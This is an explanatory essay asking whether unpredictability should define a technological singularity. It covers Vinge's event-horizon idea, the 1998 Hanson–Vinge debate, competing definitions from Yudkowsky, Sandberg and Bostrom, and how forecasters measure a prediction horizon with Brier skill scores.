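# Must a singularity be unpredictable? Unknowability as a criterion for transformative change

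## What does it mean to define a singularity by the limits of foresight?

A technological singularity is a proposed transition, driven by technology, after which human life would differ profoundly from anything before it. Writers on the subject agree on little else. Some define a singularity by how fast something grows, and others by how capable machines become. Still others, most famously the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, say its defining feature is that people living before it cannot work out what comes after.

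Under the unknowability criterion, a transition counts as a singularity only if people before it cannot predict what follows it. This is a proposal about how to use the word. It is usually paired with a factual claim, the event horizon thesis, that the world after superintelligence will be unpredictable to us. (A superintelligence is an intelligence far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task.) Whether the thesis is true does not depend on how we define "singularity". Someone could believe that no forecaster can predict what follows superintelligence and still call the event a singularity because of the intelligence involved rather than its unpredictability.

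The vocabulary comes from mathematics and from the physics of black holes, and it brings some confusion with it.

### The mathematics and physics behind the metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or misbehaves, often by growing without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Some singularities are only gaps. The function (x² − 1)/(x − 1) has no value at x = 1 but equals x + 1 everywhere else, so assigning it the value 2 there removes the singularity. Multiplying 1/x by x removes its singularity, which mathematicians call a pole. Multiplying by a power of x does not remove an essential singularity, and the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *What is a singularity?* (2014), gives exp(−1/x) at zero as the usual example.

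As x approaches zero from the right, that function and all its derivatives approach zero. If it is joined to a flat line at height zero for all negative x, even perfect knowledge of the combined curve up to the singular point gives no hint of what it does next. Someone who measured the height and every derivative at x = 0 would find zero each time and could extrapolate a flat line forever, but by x = 1 the curve has climbed to about 0.37.

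A singularity can also be the date at which a quantity in a growth model becomes infinite. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses the growth law dX/dt = gX^φ, where X might stand for a society's stock of knowledge and g is a constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity in a finite time. With φ = 2, the solution is X(t) = X₀/(1 − gX₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(gX₀). A quantity initially growing at 2 percent a year under this law is infinite after 50 years, whereas under exponential growth at 2 percent it would have multiplied by 2.7. Hardly anyone believes knowledge can become infinite, and Sandberg treats such a curve as a model that may fit well for a while and then stop applying. This kind of singularity has little to do with ignorance of the future, because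 anyone with the equation can calculate the date of the breakdown decades ahead and follow the curve almost all the way to it.

In physics, by contrast, the usual criterion for a singularity in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a path through space and time that stops short. Erik Curiel, Manus Visser and Juliusz Doboszewski write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025) that someone following it would "run out of world" after a finite time. They add that physicists have no agreed strict definition. At the center of a standard black hole, the curvature of spacetime also grows without bound. Jacobson and Sotiriou (2010), in *Might black holes reveal their inner secrets?*, wrote that general relativity could not predict what happens nearby, and that a description would presumably need a theory joining gravity to quantum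 physics, which nobody has completed. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, goes further and argues that a singularity is a gap in a model rather than an object, and that physicists can assert nothing about what lies in the gap until they change the model.

An event horizon, by contrast, is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light or other signal can reach the outside. For a body with the mass of the sun, it would lie about three kilometers from the center. An outside observer watching a friend fall in would see her slow down, redden and fade, but would never see her cross. She would notice nothing unusual at the crossing. Physicists understand horizons well. Jacobson and Sotiriou expect classical general relativity to describe them properly, and a physicist outside can use the same theory to calculate what happens to the friend for some distance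 past the horizon, though no report from her will ever arrive.

Landsman (2022) recounts in *Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem* that Einstein and David Hilbert both mistook the surface now known as the horizon for a real singularity, and that this remained the general opinion until the early 1960s. Wolfgang Rindler introduced the term "event horizon" only in 1956, in another context. Two years later, David Finkelstein found that the surface of a black hole is a one-way membrane where spacetime is regular.

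A black hole's horizon blocks observation, but the theory describing the black hole still holds there, whereas at the singularity the theory breaks down. Writers on the future tend to use the language of horizons (one cannot "see past" the event), but their argument needs the singularity. No future date can be observed from the present, so being unobservable would not set superintelligence apart. The interesting claim is that the models people use to reason about the future will fail, which corresponds to the center of the black hole.

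Hossenfelder rejects both borrowings from physics. She points out that predictability does not break down at a horizon and that the technological singularity has nothing to do with the physical one, although she grants that prediction might become impossible in practice once an artificial intelligence outstrips the people trying to predict it. A short undated note, *The event horizon is near*, defends the horizon as the better image because nothing infinite need happen there and because, to a person falling in, it always seems to lie further down. This has some merit as a picture of living through a transition without noticing a boundary. The image also fits the physical singularity. According to *Black hole singularity is a surface not a point* (2026), someone falling into a black hole and looking down never sees the singularity below, because all the light that reaches them started out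 above.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. He did not date the conversation or present the words as a direct quotation. When Ulam (1957) sent an early draft to Robert Oppenheimer, he warned that he had written it in haste.

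On a plain reading, Ulam's remark means that human affairs will not continue as before. It leaves open whether anyone could foresee what replaces them. Hossenfelder suspects that "essential" was meant in the technical sense, with the breakdown of extrapolation in mind. A later passage in the obituary gives her reading some support. Ulam describes how von Neumann drew on his vast knowledge of history to forecast events, and calls the method "a sort of analytic continuation," a mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. The power series used for this cannot reach past the nearest singular point. This evidence is only suggestive, because both phrases are Ulam's and "essential" is also an ordinary English word.

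The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." The argument does not depend on a limit to foresight, and Good used it to forecast, wrongly, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

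Vinge joined the two strands. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he says he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece published in *Omni* in January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity." In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. The center suited his point better than the horizon would have. He added that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. In his own novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), as SF Encyclopedia describes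 it, characters in suspended animation skip over the period in which the singularity apparently took place.

Most later writers cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA symposium. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because, once it arrives, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He wrote that hard science fiction writers had been the first to feel it, as "an opaque wall across the future." Their best extrapolations had once reached the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now reached it in the near future.

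In the same essay, Vinge wrote that he thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas "for me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." If superhuman intelligence is the essence, unpredictability accompanies it. Vinge's wording was also milder by 2005. His slides for *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* compare the Singularity to a singularity in mathematics, because the rules change profoundly though nothing need become infinite, and to one in physics, because what comes after is less knowable than the results of earlier advances.

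### Three schools and nine meanings

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that people began to sort them. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a bolder, strong claim.

The core claim of the school of Accelerating Change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so more change is coming than we would expect from the recent past. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which we can use to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

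The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind and be far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after a superhuman intelligence appears is "absolutely unpredictable." The argument is that you can't know where Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, will move unless you play chess at its level, and likewise you can't know what a superhuman intelligence will do unless you are at least as intelligent.

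The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, is that minds improve minds in a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what 2099 will be like. If the Event Horizon's strong claim is right, the forecaster is attempting the impossible, because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. If the Intelligence Explosion's strong claim is right, the forecast is too slow, because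 progress will by then run at the speed of machines. These two strong claims also conflict with each other. To say that the runaway will continue quickly to superintelligence is to predict something about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist, which should be impossible if that world is absolutely unpredictable.

He also complains that many definitions of the singularity lack "separate premises and conclusions." For example, an old list of frequently asked questions from the Extropians, a technology-minded futurist movement, placed it at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows, but it is unclear what follows from that. A school of thought needs an argument as well as a definition. The Event Horizon school does have an argument for its thesis, the comparison with Deep Blue, but that argument gives no reason to make unpredictability part of the definition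 of the word "singularity."

Sandberg cast the net wider and found nine meanings in the literature.

| Meaning | What the singularity consists in |
|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of still better technology |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
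| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates smarter-than-human intelligence |
| E. Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience |
| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
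| H. Inflection point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time |

"Prediction horizon" is only entry E in Sandberg's list of nine, but he counts it among the three major groupings, with accelerating change and the intelligence explosion. Forecasters also use the phrase for something measurable, the longest lead time at which the best forecasts of a stated quantity still beat a simple reference such as the base rate, but Sandberg does not use it in that sense. Entry E describes a relation between the world and what some people know, whereas the other eight describe what happens in the world and could in principle be true even if nobody were trying to foresee it. Either rapid change or superhuman intelligence could cause a prediction horizon, so entry E could hold where D fails. When Sandberg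 turns to mathematical models, he concentrates on growth and gives the prediction horizon no equation.

He also remarks that Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of the meanings at once. That seems right, and it qualifies Yudkowsky's statement that the Event Horizon thesis is the original meaning of the term. Vinge asserted the thesis, but he also said in the same essay that the essence of the singularity lay elsewhere.

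### Four roles for unpredictability

Much of the confusion arises because these texts use unpredictability in different ways. It can be the definition of a singularity, a necessary condition for one, a usual consequence of one, or a sign that one is approaching.

Vinge defined the singularity by its unpredictability in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in an archive of predictions at Elon University. He said it has that name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point." On a strict reading, any technological change whose outcome no one could foresee would qualify. Suppose an engineered virus killed most of humanity and left behind a society that nobody could have predicted. That would count as a singularity even though no intelligent machine was involved, which few people who use the word would accept.

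Strictly, the unknowability criterion makes only the less demanding claim that a singularity must be unpredictable, though it may need other features too. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, takes roughly this view. He holds that all careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. He explains discontinuity by the event horizon, beyond which we cannot understand or foresee events. On this view the virus no longer qualifies, because it lacks superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no special break in them, so Eden classes his theory as a counterargument to the singularity. The condition is somewhat loose, however, because Eden also uses "discontinuity" for any turning point in history, and people have sometimes foreseen turning points.

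If unpredictability is treated as a consequence of a singularity, it is not part of the word's meaning. This is the natural reading of Vinge's remark that superhumanity is the essence, and of what he said in the 2001 interview: after human-equivalent intelligence the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable." If forecasters had correctly described a superintelligence's effects on the world ten years in advance, those events could still count as a singularity on this view, though not if unpredictability were a definition or a necessary condition. Either the forecasters were unusually good, or the thesis that a singularity leads to unpredictability was false.

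The symptom is different in kind because it comes before the singularity. In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed signs that the singularity was near: automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, radical ideas would become commonplace faster, and science-fiction writers' trouble seeing ahead would spread to other creative work. This failure of foresight is rather weak evidence, since writers can run out of plausible futures for reasons unrelated to machines. Vinge acknowledged a similar doubt about one of his other signs, wondering whether he was just losing his imagination with age. The black hole analogy fails here because a traveler crossing a horizon gets no local sign of it, whereas Vinge expected people to feel the singularity coming for years.

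## Did Vinge mean that the future would be strictly unknowable?

Vinge's boldest statement is his remark to *Wired* that things are "completely unknowable" beyond a singularity. In the next question of that interview, published as *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) offered him an imaginary round trip through time. Vinge chose to go fifty years ahead because by then either the singularity would have happened or he could find out why it couldn't, and he would gain good information either way. Someone who believed that humans could understand nothing about the world after superintelligence would expect to learn very little from visiting a future in which the singularity had happened.

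Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson gave Vinge a chance to say how literally he meant it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people, himself included, to write about Vinge's version of the idea. I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not contribute. Thirteen people did, and Vinge answered each of them. Vinge and the commentators continued the argument on the Extropians' email list from September 6 to 20, and anyone else could join in. Eight of the commentaries reappeared in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013).

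Vinge remarked that in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. This group most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

### Bostrom's three theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three things that writers had called "the singularity." Verticality is a time when technology develops extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a time beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether they were all part of Vinge's definition. If technology developed extremely fast and superhuman machines arrived, but people could still foresee much of what followed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been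 one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question," though a useful one to settle so that people would not misunderstand one another. People can answer it differently and still agree on every fact about the machines, the pace of change and the forecasts.

Bostrom still thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature, and he worried that it created a mental block. He pointed out that the thesis rules out any knowledge of the later world, which is a stronger claim than that we know little about it. One well-founded prediction that went beyond basic physics would refute it, and he thought he could offer several.

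The choice of definition therefore matters more than the phrase "purely verbal" suggests. If the definition of "singularity" includes Unpredictability, anyone who says the singularity is likely is also saying that foresight will fail almost completely. Evidence of fast progress or increasingly capable machines does not by itself support that second claim, but a reader can easily accept both claims together.

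Vinge did not answer the test case directly. He told Bostrom that Verticality was only a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, which suggests that it was not part of his definition. His replies on Unpredictability are mixed. He wrote to the Australian writer Damien Broderick that he had wanted the word "singularity" to convey, in part, the idea of a wall or prediction horizon. But in the same reply, he reduced his notion to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past."

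Vinge presents the loss of understanding here as a consequence of superhuman intelligence. If we go by these two points, it is fairly clear that in Bostrom's test case the singularity happened and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like.

### The goldfish

Vinge's case for the strong claim rests mainly on an analogy with animals. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that faster thinking machines would take us into a regime as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals." In conversation, he often used a goldfish as the lower animal and contrasted it with a human visitor from the past. The visitor would need only a day or two to catch up with our world and would probably have a very good time, but no explanation of it could mean anything to a goldfish.

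The contrast shifts the question from whether we can predict the future to whether we could understand it. The visitor from the past could not have predicted the modern world, but we can explain it to him once he is here. If we are like the goldfish, a superintelligence could not explain its world to us even after that world had arrived.

Hanson restated the claim as "posthumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish," where posthumans are the more capable minds that might come after us. He objected that this treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand another much higher up. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a sharp line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. He argued that humans crossed that line when they acquired general language. Goldfish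 fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Once a mind can think abstractly, how well it understands other minds depends mostly on how much it knows about minds in general, and it may come to understand some that are more capable than itself.

Hanson allowed that the best account of the most advanced minds might need concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that we could not develop them or have them explained to us. The limits of a single brain did not trouble him much either, because groups of people already manage systems more complex than any one member could. He accepted that new kinds of minds might thicken the "fog of possibilities" that already obscures the future, but he saw no sharp horizon, no particular date at which the view would stop. In a fog, the view fades gradually, and a forecaster may still make out large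 features after losing the details.

This objection seriously weakens the analogy, because reasoning from the goldfish's position to our own works only if the two gaps are alike, and Hanson identified an important difference between them. But he did not show that we could keep up with a superintelligence. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can, but at one step a second, it would take about 32 years to reproduce one second of work by a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Vinge included this qualification when he summarized Hanson's view, writing that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in some general way, "though perhaps slowly."

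Bostrom accepted the comparison with goldfish in one respect. If we knew that future minds would arrange the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, we would know something important about that world but still have no idea what its pleasures felt like. In that sense, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, while many aspects of their behavior remained predictable.

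On the email list, the programmer Hal Finney questioned how much would follow from the analogy even if it held. Using insects instead of goldfish, he wrote that they probably understand nothing in our sense, but their instincts embody a rough model of the world that often works when they deal with people. A butterfly that treats every large animal as a threat will avoid the humans who want to catch it, and lice and cockroaches have done well by living among us. If we are to posthumans as insects are to us, we might still predict some simple things about them.

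### Vinge's retreat

Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only some points that gave him the opposite intuition. He said that several of these depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems. This is an awkward basis for the strong claim, because anyone who can describe superhuman minds well enough to infer that we could not understand them already understands something about them.

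Vinge then distinguished a strong and a mild version of his view. His intuition still favored the strong version, in which superhumans would be unknowable. In the mild version, which he called "still very credible," progress and technology in their world would be different in kind from what came before and less knowable. He said that "a more level-headed view of superhumanity," similar to Hanson's, had also become increasingly plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

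Vinge even described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly easily. Most of what a human mind does is unconscious, and the same might be true of a greater mind. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's, with a vast amount of unconscious work giving it what would feel like extraordinarily good intuition. We would recognize much about such a creature, though we could not match it.

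Hanson had complained that Vinge could not really believe in an opaque wall, since he admitted that he liked to think about what lay behind it. Vinge replied that he did like to speculate, and that if the transition turned out to be gradual, it would be "a matter of life and death" that people did so. He attached a short essay he had written for a British science fiction convention in 1996. In it he says that the post-human world is in a sense beyond human knowing, but he also describes one in which billions of linked minds, many of them superhuman, merge and separate as their tasks require. When they compete, the losers' knowledge survives, much as bacteria share genes and a failed company's insights can live on elsewhere. Vinge introduced the essay as one "possible flavor of unknowability," and followed the last word with "sic" and a smiley.

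On September 7, the second day of the open discussion, Hanson wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable," though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found "qualitatively less understandable" hard to object to. He thought their remaining disagreement was about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that if our descendants went on improving their technology for a billion years, they might well create superhuman minds and live in a world we would find very hard to envision. Vinge was unusual in expecting those minds within a few decades and the strange world within a few years after that.

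Vinge had defended the speed of the change by arguing that humans can test ideas in their heads far faster than natural selection can test them in the real world, and that machines would be faster still. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although human brains had not become any faster. During the following century, he added, computers became vastly faster, but the rate of progress did not increase much.

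If Hanson was right about where the disagreement lay, what sets a singularity apart is how soon the future becomes obscure. Almost everyone agrees that the very distant future is obscure. The unusual claim is that the future will be comparably obscure only decades from now, and a definition that captured this claim would have to mention dates or rates of change as well as ignorance.

In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on September 16, Vinge repeated his two points and added that the form of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted." He also ranked some possible scenarios, though he called it foolish to bet. His first choice was a very fast transition through finely distributed computing. His second was that no singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman," a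 probably gentle transition named after a book by Gregory Stock. The ranking concerns whether and how superhuman intelligence arrives, so it is compatible even with the strong claim, which covers only what happens afterwards.

Hanson conceded about half an hour later, writing "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that he had hoped to focus the debate on a specific concept, but that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come when we got superhumans.

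### How much does the weaker wording exclude?

Hanson's summary is a little unfair, because Vinge did try to say what kind of big change he meant. The difficulty is the word "qualitatively." Without it, the mild version is only the claim that future advances will be harder to understand than past ones, and that has happened before. Quantum mechanics, for example, is harder to understand than the steam engine, but people don't call the 1920s a singularity for that reason.

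Vinge partly clarified what he meant by the word on September 19, when he explained why he preferred "singularity" to "horizon." "Horizon" sounded to him too much like earlier technological horizons, which the human mind had been flexible enough to accommodate. He expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. This suggests a test based on his visitor from the past. An advance is qualitatively less understandable if no explanation could make an intelligent person from an earlier time understand it.

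Under that test, the wording excludes a great deal, including printing, farming and computers, because a patient teacher could explain any of them to an adult who had never heard of them. But the test also turns the mild version back into the strong one, with understanding in place of prediction, so Hanson's argument about general minds applies to it in full.

Vinge could be read more loosely as meaning that superhuman advances will take much longer to explain, or that we will understand less of their detail. This is easy to believe, but it is a difference of degree, and many large changes in science and technology would qualify to some extent. This reading doesn't specify how much less we must understand before a change counts as a singularity.

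A possible middle position is that people could understand each superhuman advance given time, but new ones would arrive faster than anyone could learn about them. In practice, that might be a new situation even if nothing in it were beyond human comprehension. It would depend on the speed of the transition, which Vinge left open. Max More, another commentator, thought the change would be gradual because even a superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of slower organizations. If More was right, superhuman intelligence could arrive without causing a singularity in this middle sense.

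The mild version is therefore a reasonable prediction but a poor criterion. In Vinge's two-point summary, the arrival of superhuman intelligence is enough to identify the singularity, and he expects the loss of understanding to follow. We can ask how large that loss would be without first deciding whether it is large enough to count as a singularity.

### What Vinge said later

Vinge did not move steadily from the strong claim to the mild one after 1998. He used the mild wording in his April 2005 slides for USENIX and again in the slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), which describe what comes after the transition as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before." The September slides compare the transition with changes such as fire, agriculture and the printing press, and suggest that the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom is perhaps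 the closest analogy. "Intrinsically" makes the claim somewhat stronger than "less knowable" alone, since it implies that better data or forecasters would not remove the whole difference, but the claim still allows that we could know something about what follows.

Other people's accounts of Vinge also used the unqualified word. Brand's *Vernor Vinge* summarizes a talk in which Vinge still thought a singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome, and it describes the far side of the singularity as "unknowable." Because this is a summary, it is weak evidence for Vinge's own choice of words. More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* says that Vinge used "singularity" for a point beyond which we cannot conceive of life, but it also quotes a passage in which Vinge explains the term without mentioning any limit on foresight. In that passage, the term comes from the idea that creatures smarter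 than humans will drive the world and that humanity will no longer be at center stage.

Vinge's clearest later statement is in a March 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. Vinge said he was "probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people, and again used the goldfish analogy, saying that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon. He mentioned the fish once more in 2019, in one of his last interviews, with the podcaster Mark Pesce. He evidently still found the analogy appealing, although he had admitted in 1998 that he could not refute Hanson's objection to it.

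Vinge qualified this when talking to Orban, saying that even if minds smarter than ours are beyond our understanding, that may not matter if we become smarter ourselves along the way. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom he met at the time of the 1982 panel, had agreed with everything except the word "singularity." Moravec thought the transition would be smooth and intelligible to those who took part. Vinge remembered him saying, "I intend to ride that curve, and it will be quite clear to me ..."

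## What must be unpredictable, to whom, and how far ahead?

The claim that the future after superintelligence will be unpredictable leaves out who the observer is, and several other details we would need to check it. For example, Moravec and Vinge could have agreed about every event of the coming century and still disagreed about whether anyone would understand those events, because Moravec was thinking of a participant and Vinge of an onlooker.

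Alexander Chislenko, commenting in Hanson's 1998 discussion, pointed out that every prediction is made by an observer who estimates certain quantities a certain time ahead. A claim of unpredictability therefore has to specify who is predicting which quantity, from what evidence, in how much detail and how far ahead. It also needs a standard of success, since a poor forecast may still be better than a guess.

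The significance of unpredictability depends heavily on what is unpredictable, to whom, and how far ahead. Suppose someone claims that no stock analyst in 2030 will be able to name the most valuable company of 2050. This is probably true, but it would be an ordinary failure, since analysts fifty years ago would have done no better over twenty years. Now suppose someone claims that nobody in 2030, with any evidence or tools, will be able to predict better than a coin toss whether more than a billion people will be alive in 2050. Both are claims that 2050 is unpredictable, but the second failure would be astonishing.

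### Filling in the blanks

Chislenko thought that for most people the singularity had already arrived, because they had no working model of the forces shaping civilization. A future with more and smarter machines would look about as confusing to them as the present. But large research organizations might build better and better models and come to understand the whole system more accurately than anyone before them. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and an elusive position. On this view, whether something is unpredictable depends on the observer's knowledge and abilities, which may or may not make unpredictability unsuitable as a definition of the singularity.

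The event horizon thesis is easy to accept if the observer is an average person who has given the matter little thought, but it is a much stronger claim if the observer is the best forecaster alive, with the best data and software. Vinge needs something close to the stronger claim, because his argument is about the limits of human minds in general.

Predictability also depends on the available evidence. In ecology, Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, distinguish a system's intrinsic predictability, which is how well the best possible model could predict it, from its realized predictability, which is how well a particular model does predict it. Vinge's word "intrinsically," in his 2005 slides, is a claim about the best possible model. Repeated forecasting failures show only that realized predictability is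 low, because later forecasters may do better with better data or a better theory.

Chislenko noticed that futurists kept changing which quantity they tried to predict. They plotted population growth until it slowed down, then energy use until that slowed down, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. At each stage, all of history looked like preparation for an explosion in whatever they were plotting. He compared this kind of extrapolation to once working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

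The level of detail can matter as much as the quantity being forecast. Petchey and colleagues simulated a community of competing species and forecast it with a model that left out evolution. When the simulated species evolved, forecasts of the community's total mass remained useful for longer than forecasts of a single species' abundance. One likely reason is that when one competitor declines, another takes its place. Economies may behave similarly. If so, someone could foresee roughly how much a future society will produce without knowing which firms, or which kinds of mind, will produce it.

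### Better than equal odds

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of Hanson's commentators, took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and counted a thing as at least partly predictable whenever we don't have to give every possible outcome equal probability. A few events, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain, but most predictions are about things that could turn out in more than one way. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving a Clinton victory a very high probability.

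By this standard, ruling out or discounting even one possibility makes something partly predictable, so it is hard to believe that anything is completely unpredictable. Nielsen thought that people could at least make progress on ruling things out. Physicists have good reasons to think that no machine, however intelligent, will send signals faster than light. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. We can therefore learn the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could foresee social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast in our own society.

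However, equal odds are difficult to use as the mark of ignorance, because what counts as equal odds depends on how we divide up the future. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about the world after superintelligence gives human survival and extinction a probability of one half each. If she then divides survival into prosperity, stagnation and subjection, and gives all four possibilities equal odds, survival becomes three times as likely as extinction, although she has learned nothing. For a future we know little about, there may be no obvious way to choose between these divisions.

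Odds count as foresight only if they prove more accurate than some simple alternative when we check them against what happens. Assigning unequal odds to the possible outcomes isn't enough, because an astrologer can do that for any event.

### Measuring foresight

Weather forecasters have long checked their forecasts against outcomes, and for yes-or-no questions they often use the Brier score. NOAA's *Mean Absolute Error (MAE)*, a list of scoring rules from the American weather agency, defines it as the average squared difference between the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything always scores 0.25.

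A low Brier score can be misleading by itself. In a desert town where it rains on 2 percent of days, a person who says "2 percent" every morning will score about 0.02 without ever looking at the sky. Forecasting skill corrects for this by comparing the forecast with a simple reference, usually the long-run frequency of the event. In the form that the American Meteorological Society gives in its glossary, the formula amounts to:

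skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast ÷ Brier score of the reference)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast only as good as the reference has a skill of 0. Skill has no lower limit, according to the Developmental Testbed Center's *Probabilistic Skill Scores*, so an overconfident enough forecaster can do far worse than someone who just quotes the long-run frequency.

The forecasters' prediction horizon is the longest lead time at which the best forecasts have a skill above 0. In an example with invented numbers, a team answers several hundred yes-or-no questions about technology, and half of the answers turn out to be yes, so the reference scores 0.25. The team scores 0.10 on questions about the following year, 0.20 on questions five years ahead and 0.25 on questions ten years ahead. Its skill is therefore 0.6 at one year, 0.2 at five years and 0 at ten. If nobody else does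 better, the prediction horizon for questions of this kind is between five and ten years.

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, measured such a horizon for real weather forecasts. They compared 107 forecasts, issued over about a year by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a reference built from twenty years of past weather. Each forecast came from running a model 51 times with small variations to produce probabilities. The comparison used a score that extends the Brier score from yes-or-no questions to quantities such as temperature. For the weather at a given place and moment, the forecasts scored better than the reference up to 16 to 23 days ahead, depending on the variable and the region. They kept their skill considerably longer for averages over wide areas or several days. Some slow, large-scale events are predictable much further ahead.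 In 1997, the center's first seasonal system successfully forecast an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, six months in advance. The claim that nobody can predict the weather a month ahead is therefore roughly right for rain in Paris on a particular afternoon, but wrong for the temperature of the Pacific.

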